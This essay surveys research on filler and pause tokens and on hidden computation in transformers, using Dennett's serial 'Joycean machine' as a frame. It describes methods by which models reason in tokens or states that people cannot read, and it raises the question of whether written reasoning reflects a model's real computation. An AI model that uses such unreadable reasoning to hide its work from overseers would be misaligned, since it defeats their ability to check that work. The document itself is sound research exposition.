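# Serial computation without words: filler tokens, looped transformers and continuous thoughts

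## Dennett's serial machine in the brain, and how a language model computes

A large language model is a program that continues a text one short piece at a time. On hard problems, models usually do better if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Researchers have also tried to get the benefit of extra computation without the words. Some put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Others build networks that run the same layers several times before they produce any text, or feed a model's internal numbers back to it where the next word would go.

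Nobody can simply read the intermediate computation in any of these methods. It is less obvious whether they do the same kind of work. The answer depends on the distinction between steps that must happen in sequence and work that can happen in parallel.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the stream of thought people notice in themselves, one thing after another and much of it in words, is a serial machine that culture installs on a parallel brain. He called it the Joycean machine, after the novelist James Joyce, who is known for writing his characters' thoughts as long, barely punctuated monologues. A language model that writes out its reasoning looks much like this, and the wordless methods make it possible to ask how much the resemblance depends on words.

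### Serial and parallel work

Suppose a thousand people each hold a number and want the total. One person adding alone needs 999 additions. If they all pair off and add, then pair off the results, and so on, they finish in ten rounds. Now suppose the job is to scramble a message with a good cipher, scramble the result, and repeat this a thousand times. Extra people can't speed this up, because each scrambling needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut for a good cipher.

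The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. Its width is the amount of work that can run side by side. Adding up the numbers has a lot of width and little depth, while the repeated scrambling is nearly all depth. Extra workers allow more width, but more depth takes either more time or a faster worker.

### Virtual machines

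An emulator lets a modern laptop run a Game Boy game from 1989. It uses part of the laptop's memory to record what the console's memory and registers would contain (registers are the few slots in which a processor holds the numbers it is working on). One entry in the record is the address of the game's next instruction. The emulator fetches that instruction, changes the record as the console's chip would have changed its memory and registers, moves the address on, and repeats this cycle millions of times a second.

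A laptop running a Game Boy emulator contains no Game Boy chip, but the console is there in a useful sense. The game runs, and a programmer who wants to know why it crashed will learn more by checking which instruction the emulated console had reached than by tracing voltages in the laptop. The emulated console is a virtual machine, which is a machine that exists as a pattern of states and rules, realised by software on other hardware.

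A virtual machine can work differently from its host. A laptop with several processor cores running at once can emulate a console that executes one instruction at a time. Programmers have also long done the reverse, using chips that update units one at a time to simulate networks of brain-like units that are all supposed to be active at once. Either way, one step of the virtual machine takes many steps on the host. Dennett proposes a serial machine on parallel hardware, as in the first case, but the hardware is a brain and no engineer wrote the software.

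### Dennett's account

*Précis of Consciousness Explained* (Dennett, 1993) reprints the book's short summary of its model. According to this summary, the brain has no headquarters where everything comes together. It has many specialist circuits, all active at once, which evolved for tasks such as ducking, recognising faces, grasping and picking berries. The brain also uses them for other tasks as best it can. Together, the circuits produce many fragmentary drafts of what is going on. Most fragments have a brief effect and fade, but some are promoted to further roles, "in swift succession", by the activity of a virtual machine in the brain.

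He calls this machine "von Neumannesque", after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose computer design takes instructions from memory one at a time. But in Dennett's account, no part of the brain has this serial design built in. The order arises as one coalition of specialists after another becomes dominant, and the result is not bedlam because design has shaped the trends in this activity. Some of the design is innate and shared with other animals. What he calls microhabits of thought add to it and sometimes outweigh it. People acquire these habits partly by exploring their own minds and partly ready-made from their culture as memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for units of culture that spread by copying, as genes do.

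Dennett gives three reasons for describing this as software, which Richard Rorty quotes in his review of the book in the London Review of Books. Human consciousness is too recent to be part of the brain's innate machinery. It is largely a product of cultural evolution, passed to each brain through early training. And its installation depends on countless tiny settings in a plastic brain, so an anatomist would probably not see it, however striking its effects. Similarly, opening a laptop's case doesn't reveal its software.

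The book also suggests how the habit began. Dennett supposes that early humans used to call out for help or information, and others within earshot would answer. One day somebody asked when nobody else was there, heard the question, and found that hearing it called up an answer, just as another person's question would have done. He offers this as a reconstruction of what might have happened, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it. On this account, talking to oneself can link specialized parts of the brain that may have no good connection between them. If one part can control the voice, the speaker hears its content, which then reaches everything in the brain that responds to speech. Later, in Dennett's account, people learned to talk to themselves silently.

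Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, illustrates silent self-prompting by asking the reader to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. The words prompt the reader to form the image without effort. Dennett thinks people prompt themselves in much the same way all the time, "not out loud, but definitely in words", and he wonders whether a chimpanzee could bring about such a mental act without a verbal prompt. He also cites Darwin's view that long trains of thought require language, and finds it plausible that self-exhortations and reminders keep such trains from wandering off. He leaves many of these points as open questions and wants experiments on them.

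Five features of the stream can be drawn from these texts, and each can be checked against a machine.

1. It takes its steps in order, one item giving way to the next.
2. Underneath it is parallel hardware, which does most of the work and was not made for serial thinking.
3. People acquire it from their culture, through early training and the uptake of other people's ideas and phrases, on top of some innate design.
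4. It consists largely of words that a person addresses to themselves. "Largely" matters, because the summary in the *Précis* allows that wordless images and other data structures carry some of the memes, though language carries most of them.
5. It is a narrow channel whose content becomes widely available. Few contents get through at a time, but one that does can affect a great many specialists at once.

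Dennett's nickname for the model is "fame in the brain", which Edge's short profile *Daniel C. Dennett* gives alongside the more formal name. A person is famous when many others take notice, and a content becomes famous by having effects all over the brain, without having to reach any special place. Dennett (2018) continues this line of thought in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, where he complains that theorists seldom properly ask what happens next once some content has reached consciousness.

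Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, reads Dennett as holding that the inner monologue is a by-product, with no more influence on behaviour than an engine's smoke has on the engine. She argues that it instead works like the chart a ship steers by. Readings from many instruments are combined on the chart, the ship's course is worked out there, and orders go from it to a crew who need not know where the ship is. Her reading of Dennett seems too harsh, at least for the passage in the *Précis*, where promoted fragments take on further functional roles. He is rejecting the idea of a central self who watches the monologue and gives the orders. But for any system that produces a running commentary, it is a real question whether the commentary steers what the system does next or is only a by-product.

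A second dispute is over what language does to the brain. Clark (2006), in *Material Symbols*, describes Dennett as holding that language installs a new serial virtual machine in the head and so changes how part of the brain works. Clark makes the more modest proposal that language gives the brain a new resource to work with but no fundamentally new style of processing. He compares words to a spade because a person and a spade dig together, while the person's muscles work as they always did.

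Dennett's claim that human consciousness amounts to having this machine is much more contentious than his description of how the machine works. In *Living on the Edge*, Dennett (1993) replies to critics, including those who object that babies and animals seem to be conscious without any culture to install such a machine. A comparison with language models needs only his description of the machine, so it doesn't depend on that dispute.

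### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers or close variants. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It looks up a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and this list is the starting point for everything the network computes at that position.

The network then passes the whole row through a stack of layers. At every layer, each position has a list of numbers called its hidden state, which the layer updates in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from elsewhere in the row. The layer uses each hidden state to compute three more lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys at the same position and earlier ones, multiplying them entry by entry and summing. It then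 turns these scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values. A position holding the word "it" may take most of its new information from the noun that "it" stands for. The second step, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately and seems to hold much of the model's knowledge about the world. The layer adds the results of both steps to the existing hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer.

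After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run from the bottom layer to these scores is a forward pass. The program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the scores, adds it to the end of the row, and runs the network again. In practice it stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but this does not change which computations depend on which.

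A line of notation makes the dependence plain. Write h(ℓ, t) for the hidden state that layer ℓ produces at position t. Then

h(ℓ, t) = F_ℓ( h(ℓ−1, 1), h(ℓ−1, 2), …, h(ℓ−1, t) )

where F_ℓ stands for everything layer ℓ does. Nothing from a later position appears on the right-hand side. Designers impose this because a model learns by predicting the next token, and if it could draw on later positions it would only have to copy the answer. Nothing from the same layer or a higher one appears there either. So information can go up the stack at its own position, or it can go up and across to a later token. It never goes left, and it never goes down.

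Each step in a chain of dependent computations moves up one layer, so within a forward pass no chain can be longer than the number of layers. A network of 80 layers can do at most 80 layer-steps in sequence, whether the row has ten tokens or ten thousand. Each layer does a few operations in sequence, which changes the count but not the argument. A longer row adds width, meaning more positions where the network can work at the same time. The formal theory of how much a transformer can do with a given width and depth starts from this distinction.

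The other concerns results that arrive too late. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the inventor of the Rubik's cube was born. It settles on "Hungary" at layer 50, but the part of the network that links countries with their capitals is in layer 20, which has already run. The result cannot go back to layer 20 at this position, and it cannot reach layer 20 at any later position either, because attention in layer 20 draws only on what layer 19 produced. The model can still answer if it holds a second copy of the fact in a later layer, but storing every fact at every depth would be inefficient.

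If the model writes the word "Hungary", however, the program adds the token to the end of the text, and the network turns it into a list of numbers at the bottom of the stack. Layer 20 can then work on it like any other word. In a standard transformer, this is the only way a result at the top of the stack can get back to the bottom. Attention also carries a lot of information from one position to the next without words, but only upward through the layers.

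### Why written reasoning looks like Dennett's stream

Chain of thought uses that route. If a model answers 37 × 24 at once, it has to do all the computation within the layers of a single pass. If it first writes 37 × 20 = 740, then 37 × 4 = 148, then adds the two to get 888, it feeds each intermediate result back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Each written token allows another pass through all the layers, so with 80 layers and 500 tokens of working, the longest possible chain grows from 80 layer-steps to 40,000. A given piece of written reasoning may use much less than this upper limit, because a model can write several hundred words that don't depend on one another in any important way.

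A language model is arranged much like Dennett's solitary talker. Thousands of computations run at once inside the network, and no path leads from the later ones back to the earlier ones. The output leaves the system as a word and returns as input, which lets it reach parts of the network it could not otherwise reach. A person does this through the mouth and ears, or later through a silent version of the same loop, and the model does it through what is more or less a text file. In both, the machinery is mostly parallel, and the loop makes the computation serial.

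The other features also have counterparts, at least on the surface. Models learn to write out their working from human text, including worked solutions in textbooks and forum answers. Developers now also train them by rewarding correct answers, which changes how they write it out. The steps are mostly in words, and their main reader is often the model itself, as many products show the user only a summary.

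The channel is also very narrow. Choosing one token from 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, because 2 to the power 17 is roughly 131,000. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies about 131,000 bits. Much of that capacity may be redundant, so the ratio overstates the loss, but the top of the stack clearly holds far more than one token can carry back to the bottom. Once the token is in the row, every later position can draw on it at every layer, which is the wide availability in the fifth feature.

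Chain of thought also fits the definition of a virtual machine reasonably well. Its state is the text so far, and the network and the rule for picking a token together determine the next state. To find out why a model got a sum wrong, people often look for the line with the mistake before they look at the numbers in layer 50, much as the programmer with the crashed game asks which instruction the console had reached. It is less clear how often that line gives the real reason, and Ismael's distinction between chart and smoke applies to machines too.

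The three wordless methods each change a different part of this arrangement. With filler tokens, the model still adds tokens to the row, but they are meaningless, so they carry nothing about the problem back to the bottom. A looped transformer sends hidden states back through the same layers before it writes anything. A model with continuous thoughts sends a hidden state from top to bottom in place of a word, which can carry far more information but can't be read by people.

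Two questions remain for the philosophy of mind. Does a serial virtual machine have to use language, or did humans just happen to acquire theirs through language? And when a model reasons step by step without words, how much of Dennett's description of the Joycean machine still applies? Dennett's text may allow for a serial machine that doesn't use language, because he counts wordless images among the things that shape a brain into a mind. But in that passage he gives no example of a long train of thought that uses only images.

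## Small transformers trained to compute over meaningless dots

A row of dots brings no information back to the bottom of the network, so it isn't obvious how it could help. In 2023, filler usually made no difference. Two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same on common question-answering and maths benchmarks with or without filler before the answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) pointed out that those benchmarks might not contain problems that filler helps with. They built two artificial tasks on which filler should help and trained small transformers on them from scratch.

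### The 3SUM task

In 3SUM, the model gets a list of items, each a short string of digits, and has to say whether any three different items add up to zero. The addition handles each digit place separately and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 7 + 5 gives 2 and nothing carries over. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 10. For items x₁ to xₙ, the answer is True if there are three different positions i, j and k with

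xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10) in every digit place.

The paper's example has four items: A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. One way to solve it is to add each pair, work out which item would bring the sum to zero, and check whether the list contains that item.

| Pair | Sum | Item needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
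| B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

The answer is True because B, C and D add up to zero modulo 10. Their first digits (1, 7 and 2) total 10, and so do their second digits (0, 3 and 7). These three items turn up three times, once for each pair among them.

Four items form four triples, but twelve items form 220, and the number grows with the cube of the list's length. One layer of attention relates positions two at a time. Pfau and colleagues therefore expected that a small transformer answering immediately would fail once the list was long enough. This is a rule of thumb, not a proof. They cite a theoretical estimate that a network with 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could handle lists of up to 10,000 items, but their experiments show that the estimate is far too high.

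### What the network can do at each dot

Every dot gives the network one more hidden state at each layer. Pfau and colleagues describe how a transformer could use these to solve 3SUM. In one layer, each dot attends to two items from the list, and the network adds them. One dot handles A + B, another A + C, and so on through the pairs. In the next layer, each dot attends to the whole list again to find an item that would complete the sum. At the dot for B + C, which now holds 83, attention finds 27 at D. Finally, the answer position attends to all the dots, and the model outputs True if there was a match at any of them.

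All the dots are the same token, so the network can tell them apart only by position. The researchers added extra information about position to the inputs to make this easier.

No dot needs the result from any other dot. A list of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs and would need at least that many dots, but the longest chain of dependent steps would still be three layers. A model can write the dots one at a time, like the words of a chain of thought or the items in the stream Dennett describes. But because the dots are known in advance, the network can also process the whole row at once and reach the same answer.

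### How much the dots helped

The researchers used a scaled-down version of Llama, Meta's family of open language models, with four layers and 34 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million examples and tested it on 2,000. Half the training examples had dots between the list and the answer. The other half had a written chain of thought that went through the pairs in order and gave each sum, or the letter of the third item where there was a match. The test examples had only dots. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to answer immediately, with five times as many passes through the data.

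With six items of three digits each, both versions solved the task, so the network without dots could learn 3SUM in this format. The gap widened as the lists grew. At twelve items, the network with dots still got every answer right, while the network without them got 66% right, which Pfau and colleagues call near-random.

Longer items have a similar effect. With lists of eight, the dots helped only when items had at least six digits, but with lists of ten, three digits were enough. The researchers concluded that adding integers probably wouldn't be demanding enough to show a benefit in large models, which have many more layers.

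To test whether a network that scored well was using the dots, the researchers took one trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer had 60% of them, or about 110. Fourteen items form 91 pairs, so the result is consistent with a method that sums each pair once.

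The retrained layer might have been doing the computation itself. To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with ten items of one digit each, which the network can solve without dots, and it scored 100% with 2% of the dots. So the need for dots in the harder case seems to come from the problem, not the procedure. The experiment shows that the hidden states at the dots hold information the answer depends on, but not that the network follows the pair-by-pair method exactly.

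### A task where the question comes last

The other task, 2SUM, is to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero. A transformer can do this in one pass, so the researchers made it harder by shifting every digit by its own offset. The offsets come from one of ten fixed sets, and only the last token of the input identifies which one, so the model can't undo the shifts as it reads the items. The same problem arises when a question comes after a long document.

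Here the filler repeated the disguised items, with dots in between. The repeats added no information, but they came after the token that identified the offsets, so the network could undo the shifts and compare items at those positions. The model got 93.6% of answers right with this filler, 95.1% with a written chain of thought that listed the original items, and 78.7% when it answered immediately. Filler gave about 90% of the accuracy gain from writing the steps out.

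Always giving the most common answer would score 63%, and Pfau and colleagues think the model without filler learned little beyond such statistics. Each model's score is the best of five runs, because results varied a lot between runs, so the scores better reflect what the model can learn than what it usually learns.

### Why the model didn't learn this from dots alone

The 3SUM results depended on the written chains in half of the training data. When the researchers trained only on examples with dots, using lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than when the model answered immediately.

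The likely reason is the feedback the model gets in training. In a written chain, each pair's sum is a token the model has to predict, so a mistake at the position for B + C produces a correction there. In a row of dots, the right prediction at almost every position is another dot, which the model quickly learns to predict without computing any sums. The only feedback about the arithmetic is a single True or False at the end. From that alone, the model would have to learn to split the work into 91 pairs and assign each one to a position.

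Mixing in the written chains solves this because the model can compute each sum in a chain directly from the list, without using the earlier sums. The same computation works when the earlier tokens are dots.

Pfau and colleagues then tried written chains in which later steps depend on what earlier ones found. In one example, the list is A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The chain goes through the triples but only writes about those whose first digits add up to 0 modulo 10. A, B and C qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, so the chain copies out their values and adds the second digits. The result is 2 modulo 10, so this triple fails. B, C and D also qualify, and their second digits add up to 0 modulo 10, so the answer is True. On another list, the same place in the chain could deal with a different triple or not exist.

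Training on a mixture of these chains and dots didn't teach the model to use dots. In eight of nine runs, it was no more accurate on examples with dots than a model without dots. In the ninth, on lists of ten, the model scored above 95%, but it also scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it probably made little use of them.

This suggests that the network can use a dot for work determined in advance by the dot's position, such as adding the third and fifth items, but can't easily use one for work that depends on results from earlier dots. The number of layers limits how many such dependent steps it can chain together. Formally, a transformer with a reasonable number of dots stays within a complexity class called TC0, roughly the problems that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve.

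Wordless tokens don't always have this limit. *Thinking Without Words*, a 2026 paper, describes models that learn to reason in new tokens people can't read, which it calls abstract chain of thought. The model chooses each token in turn, so unlike dots, these tokens can carry results from one step to the next.

In explanations that people write, each step usually depends on earlier ones, as in the chains that failed to transfer. Pfau and colleagues therefore expected large models to learn to use filler only if ordinary text contained enough problems that split into parallel parts, with worked solutions that split them the same way. Some large models now benefit from filler without special training, as *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found for DeepSeek.

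Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, later trained a similar small model on a version of 3SUM and looked for the hidden work with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state to see which tokens it would predict. In the first two of the four layers, the most likely tokens at the dots were mostly numbers from the written chain of thought. By the last layer, the dot ranked first and the number often ranked second. Bharadwaj concluded that the model does the arithmetic early and then overwrites it with a dot.

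However, his lists had only seven items, close to the length that Pfau's network solved without dots, and the steps in his written chains depended on one another. Half of his training examples had such a chain where the others had dots. The model might therefore rank the chain's next token second because it is the other token that could come next, whether or not the answer depends on it.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, ran into the same difficulty on a different problem. They trained a two-layer transformer to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. With feedback only on the final answer, the model did no better than chance at any length, with or without filler.

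They then gave each filler token its own training label. The first token's label was whether the string had at least one 1, the second's was whether it had at least two, and so on. Alternately adding and subtracting these labels, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. With three 1s, for example, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

Each label depends on the whole string but on none of the other labels, so the network can work them all out at once. Given these hints, the model with filler learned the task well. A model without filler, given hints suited to its own layout, did no better than guessing once the strings reached 100 digits. London and Kanade leave open whether ordinary training can find such solutions by itself.

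### Pause tokens

Six months before Pfau's paper, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) built extra positions into a language model's general training. In *Think before you speak*, they added a special "pause" token that appears nowhere in normal text. They trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on web text with pauses inserted at random places, up to a tenth of each sequence, but didn't train them to predict the pauses. They then fine-tuned the models by training them further on examples of nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer, and ignored the output until the last pause.

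The 1-billion-parameter model did better on eight of the nine tasks than the same model trained normally. The largest gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths word problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

These gains mostly disappeared when pauses were introduced only during fine-tuning. Scores rose slightly on about five tasks and fell on GSM8K. Adding full stops to a normally trained model didn't help. Goyal and colleagues suggest that normal training teaches a model to answer quickly, and that this is hard to undo. On GSM8K, 10 pauses gave the best score, and 50 lowered it to that of the normal model.

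More recent work has had better results from fine-tuning alone. Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma models on web text with up to three pauses after every real token. They gave the model a way to decide how many of the pauses to use. At each step it can output "don't know", and the next pause then gives it another chance to predict the word. Suppose that at step i it gives probability dᵢ to "don't know" and, if it does answer, probability tᵢ to the right word. The training minimises

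−log [ (1 − d₁)t₁ + d₁(1 − d₂)t₂ + d₁d₂(1 − d₃)t₃ + d₁d₂d₃t₄ ]

for a model with three pauses. The expression in brackets is the chance that the model gets the word right at whichever step it chooses to answer. Goyal's method counts only the last step, so its loss is just −log t₄.

Both methods helped on GSM8K, where a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 47.6% without pauses, 53.2% with pauses and Goyal's loss, and 53.9% with pauses and the new loss. The pauses supplemented the reasoning steps that the models wrote out in this test. The model tended to use more pauses after plural nouns such as "students" and few after fragments such as "didn", where the next token is nearly certain.

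Galashov and colleagues suggest several reasons why their fine-tuning worked when Goyal's mostly hadn't, including that they put pauses after every token and gave the first, second and third pause in a row separate identities. The separate identities resemble the extra position information in Pfau's experiments, since both let the network tell empty positions apart and use them for different things. Another method, called DIT in the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), inserts pauses where the model is least confident about the next token.

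But a gain from pause training doesn't have to come from computation at the pauses. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that pauses also change what a model keeps from its earlier training. They trained a small transformer on number sequences that followed one set of rules, then on sequences with different rules, either with or without pauses in this second stage. Both versions learned the new rules equally well, but the one trained with pauses forgot much less, and its prediction error on the old sequences was about a quarter of the other's.

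They then fine-tuned larger models with a pause at the end of each reasoning step. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the average score on five maths benchmarks by 6.3 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

When Goyal and colleagues used pauses only in the first stage of training, just two tasks clearly improved, so most of the benefit in their experiments probably came from the extra computation. For fine-tuning methods, it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from computation and how much from better training.

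Making the model larger doesn't seem to solve the learning problem by itself. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tried to train Qwen3-235B, an open model about 7,000 times the size of Pfau's, to use filler. It used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. Reinforcement learning gave the model strong preferences about which filler to use, but neither method produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

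## Large models that use filler tokens without being trained to

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps a model mainly by giving it more positions to compute in before it answers. They gave an assistant model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and replaced its written reasoning with rows of "...", up to the length of the longest reasoning it had written for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets, and it fell slightly on some.

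Filler had little room to help on most of these sets, because even written reasoning raised accuracy by less than five points. The exception was AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where written reasoning added 15 points. In informal experiments the same year, only GPT-4 benefited from filler. It gained about 10 points on GSM8K and showed no clear gain on three other maths tasks.

Newer models do better. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, Ryan Greenblatt found that several Claude Opus and Gemini Pro models gain from filler without being trained to use it. In his tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. Outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of those models, so Kaley Brauer, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks studied two large models that anyone can download, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters)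 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (one trillion).

### Four tasks with a hidden middle step

The researchers chose tasks in which the model has to find at least one value that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

- One-fact addition: "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" The model has to recall 14 and add it to get 76.
- Two-fact addition: "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Here it has to recall 74 and 6, then add them to get 80.
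- Letter position: the model has to give the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. The hidden value is Chandigarh, and the answer is h.
- Systems of equations: the prompt defines several variables with nonsense names and asks about one of them. In one example, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The steps are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. Other variables, such as aba = 93, are there only as distractions.

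The first three tasks depend on facts the model learned in training, while the equations require it to compute every value from numbers in the prompt.

Each prompt gave five solved examples with the same kind of filler, then the question, the filler and the word "Answer:". The researchers instructed the model to answer immediately. For the one-fact task, they had already removed any fact that the model couldn't reliably give when asked directly.

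| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | about 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Systems of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

The last two rows can't be used to compare the models, because Kimi K2 scored so low on the original equations that the researchers gave it an easier version. Accuracy roughly doubled in both rows. Counting filler corrected 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers on two-fact addition, but accuracy rose by only three points, so the filler must also have made many right answers wrong.

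Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on one-fact addition. Scrambled versions of the counting and alphabet sequences scored about 10 points lower, so the filler must not disrupt the model. Gains grew with filler length, then levelled off and eventually shrank.

Filler placed before the question gave no gain. This is expected if the model uses the dots to work on the question, because a position can draw only on earlier positions. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.5 on four-digit multiplication. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.7% when the word "pause" was repeated after the question, but only to 73.4% when it was repeated before the question.

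The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, a later model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. In another test, the model had to write the filler itself, which it did correctly in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, it scored 28.7% on the equations without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25.

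Filler doesn't help every large model. A 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 improved from 43% to 47% on letter position but didn't improve on addition. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained about 10 points on both multiplication and multi-step arithmetic, while DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication and none on arithmetic. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B didn't improve significantly on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable because the model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those answers, and the problems that remained were probably easier.

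The choice of filler can also matter a great deal. A list of animal names clearly helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code. The same kind of list reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers.

### From the question to the dots to the answer

An accuracy gain doesn't show what happens at the dots. The researchers behind *Reading Between the Dots* therefore looked at the attention weights first.

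At the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer, 70% to 90% of the attention goes to the instructions and the solved examples, with or without filler. Without filler, the share going to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, it drops to 3% or 4% at that layer, and the filler dots receive 13% if there are ten of them and 18% if there are a hundred.

In the middle layers, the dots in turn place 5% to 12% of their attention on the question. Later dots also attend to earlier dots. The answer position therefore gets much of its information about the question through the dots instead of directly.

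### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

Attention weights show which positions a result could have come from, but not what the result was. To identify the result, the researchers used the logit lens, a method that a writer called nostalgebraist described in 2020 and that Bharadwaj used on a small 3SUM model.

To score the vocabulary, a model rescales its top-layer hidden state, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by a matrix U that has one row of numbers for each token. The logit lens applies the same calculation to a hidden state from any layer ℓ and any position t:

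scores = U · norm( h(ℓ, t) )

This can work because each layer adds its results to the state it receives, so a state halfway up is an unfinished version of the final state. When 74 is the highest-scoring number at a dot in layer 50, a model that had to produce a number from that state would most likely write 74, even though the token at that position is a dot. The method is unreliable in early layers, where states are furthest from their final form.

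On two-fact addition with ten dots, the researchers measured how often the top-scoring number at each layer and position was exactly the right one. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first atomic number was clearest around the start of the filler. It peaked at layer 50 on the label "Filler:" just before the dots, where it ranked first in 79% of cases. The second number peaked at a later dot, at 58%. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer, and reached 88.5% at the answer position in layer 59.

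When the model answered wrongly, its hidden states usually still contained both atomic numbers but not their sum. For example, it had found 74 and 6 but failed to add them. Kimi K2 shows the same pattern. DeepSeek failed differently on a few of the letter questions. When it gave a wrong letter for a capital city, the city's name was harder to find in the hidden states.

The order in which the two numbers appear doesn't by itself show that finding the second depended on finding the first. As in the small 3SUM models, the network can process all the dots at once, so the numbers may not come from a sequence of steps like the stream in Dennett's account.

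### Moving the stored states from one question to another

A value can be readable at a dot without affecting the answer. To test whether the model uses what is stored there, the researchers moved it from one question to another.

Suppose one prompt asks for the atomic number of oxygen plus 62 (70), and another asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 62 (76). The researchers would run both prompts, then replace the keys and values stored at the dots in the silicon prompt with those from the oxygen prompt, leaving the question unchanged. If the dots hold the atomic number and the answer depends on it, the model's answer should move from 76 towards 70.

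They measured the movement by the rank of the other question's answer among the model's candidates for the next token, ordered by probability. Over 500 such pairs with a hundred dots, that answer rose from 96th to 11th.

The model gave the other question's answer outright in 13% of the pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had answered the other question correctly and this one incorrectly.

The equations gave a similar result. The researchers paired 409 questions that used the same arithmetic but had different values for the middle variable (cad in the example). After the transplant, the other question's answer moved from 236th place to 15th. The model changed its answer in 35% of the pairs but gave the other question's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes were to a third answer.

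These low rates show that the dots influence the answer but don't fully determine it. The answer position can still read the original question directly from the prompt, which may be why a transplant disrupts the calculation more often than it replaces the result.

A more precise version of the experiment used two-fact addition with 50 dots and changed only the first element, for example from tungsten plus carbon to iron plus carbon. Transplanting the whole filler region moved the other question's answer up 70 places. Transplanting just the 12 positions where the logit lens could find the first number moved it up 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12 and never produced a full swap. The second number behaved similarly. The model therefore uses each number largely from the positions where the lens finds it, which is good evidence that the lens isn't picking up an irrelevant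 trace.

### Gains that don't come from working on the question

The transplants matter because filler can also raise accuracy in other ways. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without any solved examples, and it scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting filler. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, the model still scored 60.7%. The small gain therefore didn't come from work on the particular problem. They suggest that the filler changes the positions of later tokens or how attention is spread over the prompt.

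*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that long runs of punctuation improve performance even when placed before the question, where they can't hold any information about it. It traces the effect to the first layer's feed-forward network, where the extra tokens leave fewer activations close to zero. Shifting those activations directly, with no added tokens, gives a similar benefit.

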